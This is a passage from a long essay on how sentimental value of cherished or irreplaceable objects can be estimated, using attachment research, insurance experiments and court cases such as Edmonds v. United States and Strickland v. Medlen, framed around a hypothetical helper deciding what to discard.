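People who own the same kind of object may differ in whether they would accept an identical replacement. In *Deco*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine adults aged 20 to 32 about cherished objects, as a first step towards designing AI companions based on such objects. Five were attached to the particular object and its history. One would have accepted another object with the same physical form. The other three valued the object because it connected them to a story or represented a bond with someone.

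The objects' appearance would not have revealed these differences. Three participants had bought themselves ordinary plush toys: a seal, an elephant and an aubergine. The seal's owner had taken it along every day through internships in several countries, and the elephant's owner had searched half a year for a backpack version and called finding it "a kind of destiny". Both were attached to the particular toy. The aubergine's owner used it to relieve stress and would have accepted another. Of the four owners of toys based on characters from games, films or comics, two were attached to the toy itself and two to its story or the bond it represented.

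Nine people are too few to show how common each kind of attachment is, especially since Jiang and colleagues recruited only people who had an emotionally significant object and could explain why it mattered. The helper has no such explanation. But the interviews do show that she can't safely infer from a shop label that a toy is replaceable, because a shop may sell thousands of identical seals when only one has been to all those countries with its owner.

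### What people copy

People often can't say which of their belongings matter to them. In *The Long Term Fate of Our Digital Belongings*, Marshall, Bly and Brun-Cottan (2007) carried out 12 long interviews in people's homes, mostly at their main computers. Their informants found it difficult to state or predict the value of individual files, but readily showed it through actions such as copying a file to a CD or sending it to a friend.

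One man said he wouldn't be that badly off if he deleted all 11,230 of his emails. But when he went through some of the older ones with the researchers, it became clear that he had deliberately kept some as reminders of people and events he would otherwise forget. If a software agent had asked him only whether it could empty his inbox, he might well have agreed.

The informants thought they could find or buy downloaded files and music again, but not their own photographs and documents. This distinction is useful because other people can often tell who made a file. It isn't perfect, since downloaded files can also disappear from the internet, as Marshall and colleagues point out.

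Someone who deliberately copied a file probably valued it, but the lack of a copy is very weak evidence that the owner didn't value the file. One woman said she liked to have digital things in two places, but she couldn't produce a disc to copy them to and didn't know how to copy them. Another informant had never backed up a file of almost 13,000 messages. Most informants, or people in their households, had already lost valuable things, including irreplaceable photographs and half-finished writing. A person may copy nothing because she is disorganised, busy or overconfident about her hard drive.

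Copying a photograph suggests that its owner values it, but it also means that deleting the original does little harm if the copy survives. Anyone who takes a lack of copies as a sign of neglect may therefore delete the only copy of a photograph. Copying is also weaker evidence of value now that phones and online services make backups automatically. It is still informative if the owner chose to send one photograph out of a thousand to her sister.

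### A picture of the thing

The evidence so far suggests that copies often fail to replace a cherished object. But researchers writing in The Conversation found that a photograph can make people more willing to give such an object away. They advertised a donation drive with signs in eight student dormitories housing more than 800 people. In four of the dormitories, the signs also suggested photographing sentimental items before donating them. Students there donated 1,098 items, 35% more than the 815 donated in the other four.

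The researchers repeated the drive in six all-female dormitories and found a smaller but statistically significant increase of 15%. They also gave about half of the people who brought sentimental items to a charity shop an instant photograph of what they had donated. Those who got a photograph were less likely to feel that they had lost a piece of themselves.

The experiments show that a photograph is enough for some keepsakes, but not that it would have been enough for the ones people kept. The researchers go further and conclude that people want only to keep the memories, not the things themselves. The counts covered everything the students donated, so the suggestion about photographs may have led some of them to search their cupboards more thoroughly. More importantly, the students chose what to give away. Someone attached to the object itself could photograph it and keep it, and the count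 would not include her.

The same photographs didn't make people more willing to *sell* sentimental things, or to part with things that had no sentimental value. The researchers suspected that photographs wouldn't help people throw keepsakes away either, but they didn't test this. If they were right, owners care about what happens to the object as well as about keeping the memory. An owner may accept someone else wearing her old basketball jersey but hate the thought of it in a landfill.

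Charlene Chu and Suzanne Shu found that keeping a memento can also lower the price people demand for a possession. In the laboratory part of their research, which had 250 participants overall, they gave students a water bottle with the university's name on it and asked what they would sell it for. Students who would get to keep a matching sticker asked for less than those who wouldn't, according to *Want to ease the stress of downsizing?* (Magnus-Sharpe, 2023). The bottle was new and probably had little sentimental value, so this result doesn't contradict the finding about selling keepsakes. The sticker may have eased the endowment effect, the general reluctance to give up something one owns, without reducing the deeper reluctance to sell something one loves.

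The helper can take a few seconds to photograph each doubtful item before she throws it out. The photograph saves most of what the owner would have lost if she cares only about the memory, but very little if she is like the owner of the plush seal. It is therefore a sensible precaution for things the helper already has good reason to discard, but it doesn't make it safe to discard the rest.

### Insuring a loved clock

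The studies so far concern whether an owner would accept a substitute. Her spending on insurance is one way to estimate how much she would lose. In *The Affection Effect in Insurance Decisions*, Hsee and Kunreuther (2000) found that people are more willing to insure an object they have more affection for, even when the payout is the same. People are also more willing to go to some trouble to claim a fixed payment for damage to an object they loved.

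*The Affect Heuristic*, on Read the Sequences, describes a study in which people imagined shipping an antique grandfather clock to a new city. Some were told the clock was a present from their grandparents on their fifth birthday, and others that it came from a remote relative and they had no special feelings for it. In both cases, an insurance policy would pay $100 if the clock got lost. Those with the grandparents' clock said they would pay more than twice as much for the policy.

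Cook and Graham's theory gives no reason to expect this. Suppose insurance pays $100 if the clock is lost, and the chance of loss is 5%, so a fair premium is $5. The owner's affection for the clock should raise what she would pay for the insurance only if it makes an extra dollar more useful to her after the loss. If it doesn't, as in the logarithmic example with the letters, she should be willing to pay about $5, however much she loves the clock.

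The owner would pay about twice as much only if a dollar became about twice as useful to her once the clock was gone. If utility is logarithmic and losing the clock felt like a drop in wealth, it would have to feel like losing half of everything she had, and few people are that attached to a clock.

Hsee and Kunreuther explain the effect with a "consolation hypothesis". People see the insurance payment as a token of consolation, and they want more consolation when they have lost something they loved. On this account, a cheque for the lost clock comforts the owner in a way that $100 already in her bank account doesn't, whereas standard theory treats the two sums as the same.

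*The Affect Heuristic* presents the result as a bias, though one of the less irrational ones. The policy doesn't protect the clock, so wanting to protect a more valuable clock isn't a good reason to spend more on insurance. The policy also gives the movers no reason to be more careful, because the insurer is a separate company. The essay concedes that the subjects might have been buying consolation.

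If people were seeking consolation, it is hard to see their choice as a mistake. People also pay for comfort when they send flowers or put up a headstone. Suppose a claim takes four hours and the owner values her time at $30 an hour. She gives up $120 to collect $100, which is foolish if she wants only the money but reasonable if the consolation is worth more than $20 to her. This defence works only if the cheque would comfort her. If she buys the policy because her affection for the clock makes everything connected with it look more valuable, and the cheque turns out to mean nothing to her, the charge of bias is right. The experiments don't settle whether compensation comforts people. A better test would give the same sum to people who had really lost something, describe it to some as compensation and to others as an unrelated refund, and see whether the first group felt better.

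The original studies were also small. Law and Feldman (2023), in *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #395*, list samples of 83, 89, 46 and 98 people for the four they planned to repeat. The differences between groups were moderate to large, from 0.48 to 0.82 standard deviations, but all the choices were hypothetical. Bence Palfi, who reviewed the plan, worried that participants might guess the expected answer if they were told an object was very important to them and then asked how far they would drive to make a claim for it. Law and Feldman replied that people who see only one version rarely guess what a study is about and have no reason to please researchers they will never meet. Chambers (2023), in *Understanding how object-oriented emotional attachment influences economic response to loss*, accepted the plan in principle in June.

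Whichever explanation is right, the premium measures how much the owner wants a $100 cheque if the clock is lost, not what the clock is worth. If she pays $10 to cover a 5% risk, the helper might divide $10 by 5% and wrongly conclude that the clock is worth $200. She might pay ten times as much per unit of probability to prevent the loss. Cook and Graham showed that an owner who buys no insurance at all may value the clock even more.

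People's insurance choices are an unreliable guide to how much a loss matters, even for ordinary goods. *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets* calls expected utility theory "a remarkably poor theory" of how and why individuals buy insurance, and adds that people tend to buy cover when they shouldn't and refuse it when they should. *How do people value extended warranties?* found, in two field surveys on consumer products, that the emotional benefit people expected from a warranty best predicted whether they would buy one and how much they would pay. Their decision to buy also depended on how bad it would be to have no cover, not on how likely they were to need it.

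If owners of keepsakes do the same, asking what they would pay for safety won't reveal the protection value V. Suppose an owner would pay $50 to cut the risk of losing her letters by one percentage point, and also $50 to cut it by five. Her answers imply a V of $5,000 and $1,000 respectively, and neither figure is obviously right.

### Prices for buying and selling

In Yang and Galak's Christmas study, participants said that if they had to sell, they would ask proportionally more for presents than for things they had bought. So sentimental value raises selling prices, as one would expect. Konner uses this result to answer economists, who sometimes claim that presents waste money. On their view, if you spend $100 on a present that the recipient would have paid only $60 for, the other $40 is a "deadweight loss".

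The amount is harder to interpret. Hanemann's theorem implies that buying and selling prices will diverge when a thing has poor substitutes, and auctions run by Shogren and colleagues mostly supported this. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found a similar pattern in their 2002 review of the research, where the ratio of selling to buying prices was highest for goods with no market and lower for ordinary private goods. Keepsakes have about the worst substitutes of anything people own, so the choice between asking for a buying price and asking for a selling price should matter most for them.

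Substitutes can't be the whole explanation, because trivial changes also affect people's answers. The price of the water bottle was higher when its owner couldn't keep a sticker. *Essays on Uncertainty and Hedonic Adaptation* (Yang, 2014) describes experiments in which people would pay substantially less for a risky prospect called a "lottery ticket" or a "gamble" than for one called a "gift certificate" or a "voucher". The label didn't affect the price at which they would sell. If labels matter as much for keepsakes, an owner might offer less for "a gamble on keeping the letters" than for "a safer place for the letters", even if both reduced the risk equally.

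Feelings may also change how much money matters to the person answering. Lasaleta suggests that marketers use nostalgia so often because it encourages people to part with their money. An owner who is reading her mother's letters when the helper rings might name a higher price for them than she would at the office, even if she valued them equally in both places. No one has shown this effect for keepsakes, but it is a reason for caution because asking about a keepsake is likely to make its owner nostalgic.

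### Refusing to name a price

Some people won't name a price at all. In 1997, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade for others, especially for money. People who hold one may get angry when someone suggests a trade. They may also care little about quantity, so that destroying one ancient forest seems as wrong as destroying several. The spouses who were horrified at the idea of selling their wedding rings seem to have held a protected value, and perhaps so did the people who wouldn't sell keepsakes with or without a photograph. The researchers who ran the photograph study suggest that participants disliked putting a monetary value on keepsakes.

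A refusal to sell is good evidence that the owner sees no sum as equivalent to the ring, but not that she values the ring above everything else. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people often gave way on their protected values when the harm was small or unlikely enough. Someone who would never sell her ring may still risk losing it by wearing it to the beach. If the helper treated the refusal as an infinite price, every option would again come out as infinitely bad.

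A refusal to sell can also be a reaction to being asked. An owner may see selling her dead mother's letters as a betrayal, but losing them in a flood as only a misfortune. Her refusal then reflects both her attachment to the letters and her disgust at the idea of selling them. The helper isn't proposing a sale, so only the owner's attachment is relevant to how careful the helper should be.

### How long will it hurt?

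People's valuations of a future loss also depend on how bad they expect to feel. In a 1998 paper, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that people overestimated how long they would feel bad after the end of a romance, the denial of a permanent university post, an election defeat and several other disappointments. They argued that people forget how good they are at explaining away and recovering from bad events, which they called "immune neglect".

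Some people interviewed by Marshall and colleagues sounded as though they had recovered in this way. One compared a recent computer crash to a house fire and said, "You have to move on." A student thought she had found a CD of an old assignment about birds and called it "something I just never want to throw away." When it turned out to be a different CD, she said she wouldn't be all that bothered by not having the assignment. She may have overstated her attachment at first or been making the best of a disappointment afterward, but the helper would have got opposite instructions from her before and after she learned it was the wrong CD.

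This doesn't justify discounting every sentimental loss, because Gilbert and colleagues didn't study lost keepsakes, which may be different. Yang and Galak found that pleasure in an object fades more slowly when the object has sentimental value, and grief over losing it might fade more slowly too. But Yang and Galak's participants presumably still had their presents, so the studies don't show how people felt after losing them.

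The duration of grief may also be the wrong measure of a loss. If Fletcher is right that a keepsake isn't only a means to pleasure, its owner can recover quickly and still have lost something she had good reason to want. Suppose she would pay $600 to save the clock because she expects to grieve for years. Learning that she would feel better in a month should lower that figure. But if she already expects to feel better in a month and would still pay $600, the research on prediction gives the helper no reason to lower it.

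### Asking about a swap

If the helper can send the owner only one short message, it should ask whether an identical clock would do. Even a three-year-old can answer that kind of question about a blanket, and the owner can answer it without putting a price on anything. The helper could then ask which of two things the owner would save if she could save only one. Her answer would at least rank them, though she would still be predicting how she would feel.

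If the owner doesn't reply, the most dependable signs of sentimental value are visible links to a person or event: a dedication, handwriting, the wear left by someone's hands, or the same object in several family photographs. Deliberate copying is also a good sign. Long storage of something useless is a weaker sign, because people also keep junk. A high price is not a sign. The helper should be slow to conclude anything from a lack of signs, since the plush seal had none that a stranger could recognise.

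Stated sums are weak evidence of how large a loss would be, but the helper can still use them if she considers the whole range. Suppose the owner once said that she would pay $300 to keep the clock and wouldn't sell it for less than $2,000. If an action has a one in fifty chance of destroying the clock, the expected loss is $6 on the first figure and $40 on the second. A precaution that costs $5 is worth taking on either figure, and one that costs $50 is worth taking on neither. If it costs $20, the answer depends on which figure she uses. The $300 is the better figure for valuing the precaution, because V lies near the ransom value when the loss is a small part of the owner's wealth. But $300 may be too low if the owner wasn't thinking about her grandmother when she named it.

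## How do courts put a price on property that cannot be replaced?

If the helper throws out the mother's letters and the owner sues, a judge or jury has to name a single sum rather than a range. American courts have done this for lost photographs, wedding veils and dogs, often awarding far less than the owners wanted. Anyone who wants to use these awards to estimate the size of a loss needs to know how courts arrive at them.

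These cases fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as carelessly breaking someone's property. Deliberately taking or disposing of another person's property is a tort called conversion, and an honest mistake about whether the owner agreed is not always a defence. Damages should return the victim as nearly as possible to her position before the wrong. No sum can do that for someone who has lost her mother's letters, so courts need a rule about which parts of her loss to count.

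Many courts take their rule from the Restatements of Torts, which set out judge-made law. The American Law Institute, a private organisation of lawyers, judges and scholars, writes the Restatements, and they bind nobody until a court adopts them. Section 911 of the second edition and its official comments cover the value of property.

### Market, shop, owner

Courts start with market value. One Alaskan judge told a jury that this is the price a fully informed buyer would pay a fully informed seller in an ordinary sale. For the silver coin in the flat, this is about $1,000, and the owner can use the money to buy another.

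Market value works badly even for used household goods. In *Crisp v. Security National* (1963), an insurance case quoted at length by Justice Carver in *Bond v. A. H. Belo Corp* (1980), the Texas Supreme Court noted that people can sell such things only at a considerable sacrifice. But awarding the owner the price of a new replacement may leave her better off than before. Suppose her coffee machine cost $300 new, is halfway through its life and would sell for $60. She couldn't buy a similar machine for $60, but $300 would buy her a new one to replace an old one. Under the Restatement, she would get the replacement cost less depreciation, which is $150. *Damage to Property Without Market Value* (Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, 2018) points out that an insurer may owe her the full $300, but only because her policy promised it.

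If the property is damaged but not destroyed, a court may award the cost of repair. For an injured pet, the award can greatly exceed the market price, because judges don't want owners to let an animal suffer when treatment costs more than the animal would sell for.

When property has no adequate market price and no replacement, courts turn to its value to the owner. The Restatement's examples include a dog that obeys only one master and a manuscript that is useful to its author but would not sell. The author can recover the value of the time it would take to write the manuscript again. That is a sensible measure for a manuscript because the author can reproduce it, but nobody can reproduce the third example, a family portrait. For the portrait, comment *e* to § 911 allows the owner to recover its "special value to him", as shown by its original cost, quality and condition when lost, but forbids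 damages for sentimental value.

### Three photographs of Rasim Deniz

In March 2002, the FBI dismissed Sibel Edmonds, a contract translator who had complained about security breaches. Staff escorted her out without letting her collect her things, which included three photographs of her late father. The government later admitted that it had converted the photographs and disputed only their value. Edmonds asked for $150,000, and the government offered $5 for each photograph.

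Judge Rosemary Collyer decided the case, *Edmonds v. United States*, in 2008. The first photograph showed Deniz in school uniform in about 1948, when an Iranian high school for gifted but poor children accepted him. The second, taken a few years later, showed him receiving a silver medal for running. The medal won him a university scholarship, and he became a well-known surgeon. The third showed him at his daughter's wedding in 1992.

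Collyer awarded $2,500 for each of the first two and $5 for the third. Edmonds still had the negatives of her wedding photographs and claimed no special value for that one. She also had more than 130 other photographs of her father, but none from his high school years, and she believed no others existed. Collyer did not treat the 130 as substitutes, because they did not show the same moments. This is similar to Martin's point that a thing is always unique in some particular respect.

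Collyer gave several other reasons for the $2,500. The two photographs were in good condition. They recorded critical moments in Deniz's life, and Edmonds was close to him and had modelled her own life on his. She had also been trying to get the photographs back since the day she was dismissed, first by complaining to the FBI's internal investigators and then by hiring lawyers.

Collyer gave no weight to the claim that the photographs would have made a future book more valuable. Edmonds had no publishing contract, and neither of her two experts could put a figure on what the photographs would add, though one had written that every photograph connected with a book was "worth its weight in gold".

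The opinion contains no calculation of the $2,500. Original cost can't explain the figure, because the photographs had cost Edmonds nothing, and neither can condition, since the wedding photograph was presumably in good condition too. Collyer expressly followed the rule that sentimental value doesn't count, but the remaining reasons concern what Edmonds's father meant to her, which most people would call sentiment.

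Perhaps the difference is in the evidence. Anyone can check whether other photographs exist, what they show and whether the owner went to a lawyer, but not how sad she is. On this reading, "special value" is the part of an owner's attachment that she can prove without relying on her feelings, and a judge then has to express it as a round sum of money.

Edmonds's legal bills offered another way to estimate the amount. She had paid one firm $30,000 and another $18,569, and she attributed a quarter of the first bill and half of the second to the search for the photographs. That comes to about $16,800, more than three times the award, which might suggest a ransom value well above $5,000. But the estimates were her own, she may have been fighting the FBI partly on principle, and an earlier settlement of $65,000 had covered her claims and legal fees in another suit. Collyer used the search as proof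 that the photographs had special value but ignored its cost.

### How much feeling is allowed?

Collyer followed the majority of American courts. Virginia's highest court had refused to award sentimental value for family portraits as early as 1917, and a federal court in California held in 2001 that trophies and yearbooks must be valued rationally. The rule has an obvious weakness. Courts use value to the owner because the market price is too low to compensate her, but if they leave out her feelings, the award may still be too low for the same reason. Weiner (2025), in *The Restatement of Torts and Recovery for Loss of the Human-Pet Bond*, describes this as a "strange logic".

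A minority of courts consider the owner's feelings when they value lost property. The best-known Texas case, *Brown v. Frontier Theatres* (1963), arose from an electrical fire at a drive-in cinema where a family lived as caretakers. Mrs Brown lost her grandmother's wedding veil, shoes and lace collar, her grandfather's pistol, her great-grandmother's watch and two bedspreads handmade by even earlier ancestors. The Texas Supreme Court held that when property's main value is sentimental, the owner should receive its reasonable special value, "taking into consideration the feelings of the owner". On the same day, the court excluded sentiment in *Crisp* because that case concerned ordinary clothes and furniture.

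Carver applied *Brown* to lost papers in 1980. Becky Bond, who was adopted, had filled an envelope with photographs, birth records and newspaper cuttings while searching for her biological parents and brothers. She lent it to a reporter at the *Dallas Morning News*, and it disappeared, apparently when the office moved things around. When the reporter said at trial that the papers had sentimental value, the judge told the jury to ignore the remark. The two sides agreed that the papers were worth $2,500 without sentimental value and more with it. Carver held that Bond was entitled to the larger amount and sent the case back to determine that amount.

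In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug* (1979), the Washington Supreme Court reached a similar position by narrowing the word "sentimental". The court reasoned that nobody could recover damages for the death of a spouse or child if the law excluded every value that depends on feeling. It read the exclusion as covering "indulging in feeling to an unwarranted extent", or being mawkish. *Campins v. Capels* (1984), an Indiana case about rings that a man had won in motor racing, allows compensation for the feelings that such an object normally produces, but not a large award for an unusual attachment.

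Even the minority doesn't simply ask what the thing was worth to its owner. Carver cites a 1916 Missouri decision that bars the owner from telling the jury what sum she would put on her heirlooms. The jurors must work out the value from the circumstances. This is a reasonable precaution, since a claimant who names $150,000 hopes to receive that sum and will never have to pay it.

This precaution leaves owners with unusual attachments undercompensated. Under *Campins*, the plush seal that its owner took to internships in several countries might be worth little more than any other plush seal, and Cohen's eraser little more than any other eraser. A jury could easily understand why the mother's letters matter, because most people would treasure such letters. A helper who knows what the seal means to its owner has to care about it as well, even if a jury would find the attachment odd.

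### The price of blank tape

Police in Anchorage searched Steven Landers's home, found a large quantity of marijuana plants and seized other property. They later disposed of some of that property without telling him, including family and wedding photographs and videotapes he had made of events in his life. The trial judge excluded all evidence of sentimental value and told the jurors to award only market value. The jury awarded him $1 for the photographs and $25 for five tapes.

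On appeal, Justice Rabinowitz (1996), in *Landers v. Municipality of Anchorage*, compared three standards: market value, value to the owner without sentiment, and value to the owner with sentiment. The Alaska Supreme Court chose the second and ordered a new trial on the value of the photographs and tapes. This middle standard still allowed little money, because Rabinowitz defined value to the owner as actual monetary loss. Landers could recover the cost of buying and developing the film and of buying blank videotapes. The first jury's $25 already came to $5 a tape, which may be about what blank tapes cost.

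The cost of blank tapes doesn't replace anything Landers would have missed. Under Goodin's distinction, the award achieves little, because it gives him back the means to record a wedding that is already over, and the sum is too small to help him pursue any other end. The court chose the cost of film because it wanted damages that didn't rest on "considerations which are difficult to measure", but that cost, though easy to measure, has almost nothing to do with the loss.

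Collyer and Rabinowitz both relied on comment *e*. One reading of it led to a $5,000 award for two old photographs, while under the other the award would have been the price of a few prints, and Edmonds had paid nothing for her father's photographs. The size of an award therefore depends less on whether a court accepts "sentimental value" than on whether the judge treats original cost as the limit of special value or only as one piece of evidence.

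Original cost also stays fixed while the owner's attachment may grow. Butler's *Something Old, Something New*, a law firm's survey, describes a court that upheld a jury's award to a homeowner for family photographs, a family Bible, the rosary from her first Communion and things her husband had built for her. The court accepted that these items had lost monetary value with age but found that they had become more valuable to her. That finding fits Yang and Galak's results on keepsakes better than any rule that subtracts depreciation from the purchase price.

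### A veil, a pistol and a dog

In June 2009 a mixed-breed dog called Avery escaped from the Medlen family's garden in Fort Worth, Texas, and animal control officers picked him up. Jeremy Medlen came to collect him but didn't have enough money for the fees, and the shelter hung a "hold for owner" tag on the cage. Carla Strickland, a shelter worker, mistakenly put Avery on the euthanasia list, and the family learned of his death when they returned a few days later.

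The Medlens' dog, Avery, had little or no market value, so they relied on *Brown*. They argued that if the law counts a dog as property, and owners can recover sentimental value for property, they should be able to recover it for a dog. An appeal court agreed. In *Carla Strickland v. Kathryn and Jeremy Medlen*, Justice Willett (2013) reversed that decision for the Texas Supreme Court. He left *Brown* in place for heirlooms but applied an 1891 case about three poisoned Newfoundlands to dogs. Each Newfoundland would have sold for $5, but the owner received $25 for each because they were useful. One, for example, barked differently for men, women and children. Willett held that a dog's special value means only this kind of economic usefulness.

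Willett's first reason for treating heirlooms differently from dogs is that owners are attached to them in different ways. An owner's attachment to an heirloom is "sentimental", exists from the moment she acquires it and depends on the past it recalls. Her attachment to a dog is "emotional", grows over time and depends on the dog's own attributes, especially its companionship.

This doesn't describe heirlooms very well. Edmonds's photographs presumably mattered more to her after her father died, and the homeowner's rosary gained value over the years. It may not describe dogs well either, if Grau is right that someone can love the dog herself and not only her traits.

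Even if Willett is right about both attachments, his reason for a smaller award for a dog is strange, because he says that an owner's attachment to a pet is *more* than her fondness for an heirloom. There is some case for a smaller award, since another dog can also provide company and protection, whereas nothing can replace the grandmother's veil. But Willett doesn't argue that the loss of a dog is smaller.

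The Medlens tested the distinction by imagining that they had kept Avery's stuffed body after a natural death and someone had carelessly destroyed it. They argued that they could have claimed sentimental damages for that loss, so killing the living dog would cost less than ruining his remains. Willett was unpersuaded, but he didn't say whether a stuffed dog would count as an heirloom.

His other reasons are stronger, and they don't depend on what the family lost. Texas allows damages for lost companionship only between spouses and between parents and children. An owner who could claim for a dog would therefore recover something the law denies her for a brother or a best friend. Courts would also face a great many claims, since about 62% of American households owned a pet. Groups including the American Kennel Club warned that vets and shelters would face more lawsuits and raise their prices,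 and that poorer owners would then have more animals put down. Their warning resembles Cook and Graham's worry that full compensation leads to too much spending on safety.

Willett also feared that owners would manipulate the rule. The owner of a champion worth $20,000 could recover at most $20,000, while the owner of a frail old dog with no market value could ask for any amount. The owner of a valuable service dog could therefore recover more by calling it a "worthless mutt" that the whole family adored. Owners of heirlooms face the same temptation, because under *Brown* special value replaces market value whenever it is greater. But claims about heirlooms are much rarer, so a court can tolerate some exaggeration.

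A fixed limit would deal with much of this problem. Willett notes that Tennessee allowed up to $5,000 in non-economic damages for a pet's death and exempted vets and shelters from negligence claims. He thought legislators should set such limits. He may be right, but then the Medlens lost partly because of a view about who should make the rules. Their loss therefore doesn't show how careful a shelter worker should be with the next dog that has a tag on its cage.

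A comment in the Third Restatement, which Willett cites, rejects claims for emotional harm from careless damage to property because such harm is "insufficiently frequent or significant". This is almost the opposite of Willett's concern that claims would be too frequent. The comment also acknowledges that losing a pet or a sentimental possession can cause real and serious harm, and that the law has to draw lines that are sometimes arbitrary.

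### Malice and mistake

The American Law Institute has since expanded damages for emotional distress in cases of intentional torts against property, including conversion. Section 21 of the Third Restatement's volume on remedies, which its members approved in 2023, allows these damages if the situation made distress particularly likely. The distress doesn't have to be severe.

In one illustration, based on a California case, a man beats his neighbour's dog with a baseball bat. A jury awards the neighbour $2,600 for vet's bills, $20,000 for distress at the deliberate attack and $16,000 for distress on a separate negligence claim. She may keep the $20,000 but not the $16,000.

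Weiner welcomes § 21 but doubts that it will change much. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the circumstances made distress especially likely, based on the owner's relationship to the property and how outrageous the defendant's conduct was. Judges who dislike such claims can therefore block them. Many courts have also required owners to prove a separate tort, intentional infliction of emotional distress, which has much stricter conditions, and § 21 doesn't clearly rule this out. When Weiner wrote, the Institute had yet to draft the volume's section on value, and she worried that it would repeat the old wording of § 911.

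However, Weiner did not want that section to allow sentimental value, because an owner who recovered for feelings both as part of the thing's value and as distress would be paid twice. She would compensate feelings only as distress, and so mainly when the wrong was intentional.

The American Law Institute's *Annual Meeting Daily Update* (2026) reports that members gave the volume on remedies its final approval on 18 May. According to the press release on the Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2026), the approved drafts represent the Institute's position until it publishes the official text. Each state's courts still have to decide whether to follow the drafts.

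This does little for owners whose property is destroyed through carelessness. In *Reconsidering Negligent Infliction of Emotional Distress for Loss or Injury*, Weiner describes a man in Washington State who had to hold down his howling dog while a vet bungled its euthanasia. He recovered nothing for his suffering. There are exceptions, such as a June 2025 ruling in which a New York trial court allowed a claim by a woman who was walking her son's dog on a lead when a driver hit it. Weiner would also allow claims against vets for gross negligence that causes serious distress, but not against most drivers.

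Suppose a resentful former husband burns the mother's letters, or the helper throws them out by mistake. The owner might recover damages for her distress from the husband under § 21. The helper's mistake might also count as conversion, because she meant to dispose of the papers, but it would hardly be outrageous enough for a judge to allow damages for distress. The husband's malice may itself hurt the owner, so her two losses may not be quite equal. But the letters are gone either way, and the awards would differ largely because of the defendants' conduct. When the helper decides how careful to be, she shouldn't value the letters less just because their loss would be accidental.

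### A premium for losing a home

Governments can force people to sell their homes for roads and other public projects. The US Constitution requires "just compensation", which normally means market value. This is less than many owners would accept, since anyone willing to sell at that price could already have done so. Lee (2016) discusses the owner's loss of autonomy and sentimental value, which the market price may leave out.

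Some laws add a fixed premium to market value. A 2006 amendment to Michigan's constitution requires the government to pay at least 125% of market value when it takes someone's principal residence. In England, the Land Compensation Act 1973 gives qualifying owners who lose their homes to compulsory purchase a home loss payment of 10% of market value, subject to a minimum and a maximum that the government periodically revises.

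These premiums avoid most of the difficulties in the cases on photographs and dogs. Owners don't have to prove an attachment, they gain nothing by exaggerating, and both sides can predict the payment. But the payment depends on the price of the house, and there is little reason to think that attachment does. Suppose two neighbours in Michigan own houses worth $200,000. One moved in last year and would have accepted $205,000. The other raised a family there over forty years and wouldn't have accepted less than $320,000. Each receives $250,000 at the minimum rate, so the first gains $45,000 and the second loses $70,000. The owner of a $1 million house receives a premium of $250,000, five times theirs, even if she has no attachment to it. England's minimum and maximum payments reduce such differences but don't remove them.

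The 25% is therefore not an estimate of what a home means to its owner, and the helper would be wrong to add 25% to the sale price of everything she finds. Letters that would sell for nothing would still be valued at zero. The premiums do show that lawmakers in both places thought market value was too low, even for a kind of property that people buy and sell every day.

### Using an award as an estimate

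An award could in principle measure the owner's compensation value C, since damages should leave her as well off as she was before the loss. Awards for photographs and pets fall short of C for reasons that have little to do with the size of the loss. Judges leave out what the owner can't prove, and they prefer measures that other courts can apply consistently, such as the price of film. They also limit awards because they expect exaggerated claims, or because a generous rule would raise vet fees for everyone.

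Owners who sue may end up with less than the award. The jury gave Landers $771 for all his lost property. The city had offered him substantially more before the trial, so the judge ordered him to pay its costs and legal fees, although an appeals court later cancelled the order for fees. Few people would take that risk over a box of photographs. A removal firm that budgets only for the damages it expects to pay will therefore count most lost photographs as costing nothing.

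Suppose the helper is considering a shortcut that has a one in fifty chance of destroying two photographs like those of Rasim Deniz. At Collyer's valuation, the expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000, or $100. If she follows Rabinowitz and buying and developing the film costs $10, it is 20 cents. At the $150,000 that Edmonds asked for, it is $3,000. A $30 precaution would be worth taking in Washington, D.C., but not in Alaska, although the owner would miss the photographs just as much in either place.

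The helper can still learn from the distinction between the photographs in Collyer. The two that nothing could replace brought five hundred times as much as the one with surviving negatives. The exact ratio means little, because $5 was a nominal sum and $2,500 a round one. But the helper should check whether the negatives exist before taking the shortcut.

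## When does the law prevent a unique loss instead of pricing it?

If the mother's letters turn up in a dealer's shop, a judge can order the dealer to give them back without working out what they are worth. Courts in most English-speaking countries usually award money for a wrong or a broken promise, but they make an exception when money wouldn't get the claimant what she has lost or is about to lose. Lawyers call an order to carry out a contract, for example by delivering a painting, specific performance. An injunction is an order to do something or, more often, not to do it.

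### A horn, an altarpiece and a tobacco box

The exception dates from when England had two sets of courts. The common law courts could make a man pay for keeping someone else's property, but he could usually keep it if he paid. The Court of Chancery, whose rules were known as equity, could order him to hand it over and jail him if he refused. The chancellor acted only if the claimant had no adequate remedy in the common law courts. Bray (2015), in *The Supreme Court and the New Equity*, notes that this condition once stopped a single judge from being overwhelmed.

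*Pusey v Pusey* (1684) concerned an ancient horn, reputedly connected with King Canute, which symbolised a family's right to its estate. In 1735 the Duke of Somerset sued Cookson for a silver altarpiece with a Greek inscription to Hercules. Cookson had bought it knowing that the duke claimed it. According to Casebriefs' *Duke Of Somerset v. Cookson*, the duke wanted it back undefaced, and Cookson answered that the duke should have sued for damages in a common law court. Chancery let the duke's claim proceed.

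In *Fells v Read* (1796), a club of former overseers of the poor wanted its ornamented silver tobacco box back. The judge, Lord Loughborough, said a jury might not have given twopence for the Pusey horn beyond its value by weight. He thought it unjust to leave an owner at the mercy of a valuation by people who didn't share his feelings. American judges later had the same difficulty when awarding damages for lost photographs, but Loughborough could avoid it because the box still existed and could be returned.

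The English cases that a Pennsylvania court reviewed in *McGowin v. Remington* (1849) treated title deeds, valuable paintings, heirlooms and a finely carved cherry stone as things that "cannot easily, or at all, be replaced". Courts didn't always order delivery of such things. In *Falcke v Gray* (1859), counsel for the buyer of two rare vases argued that their value was "purely fanciful", since it depended on what one or a few people felt about them. The court accepted that it could order the seller to deliver such things, but refused because the agreed price was far too low.

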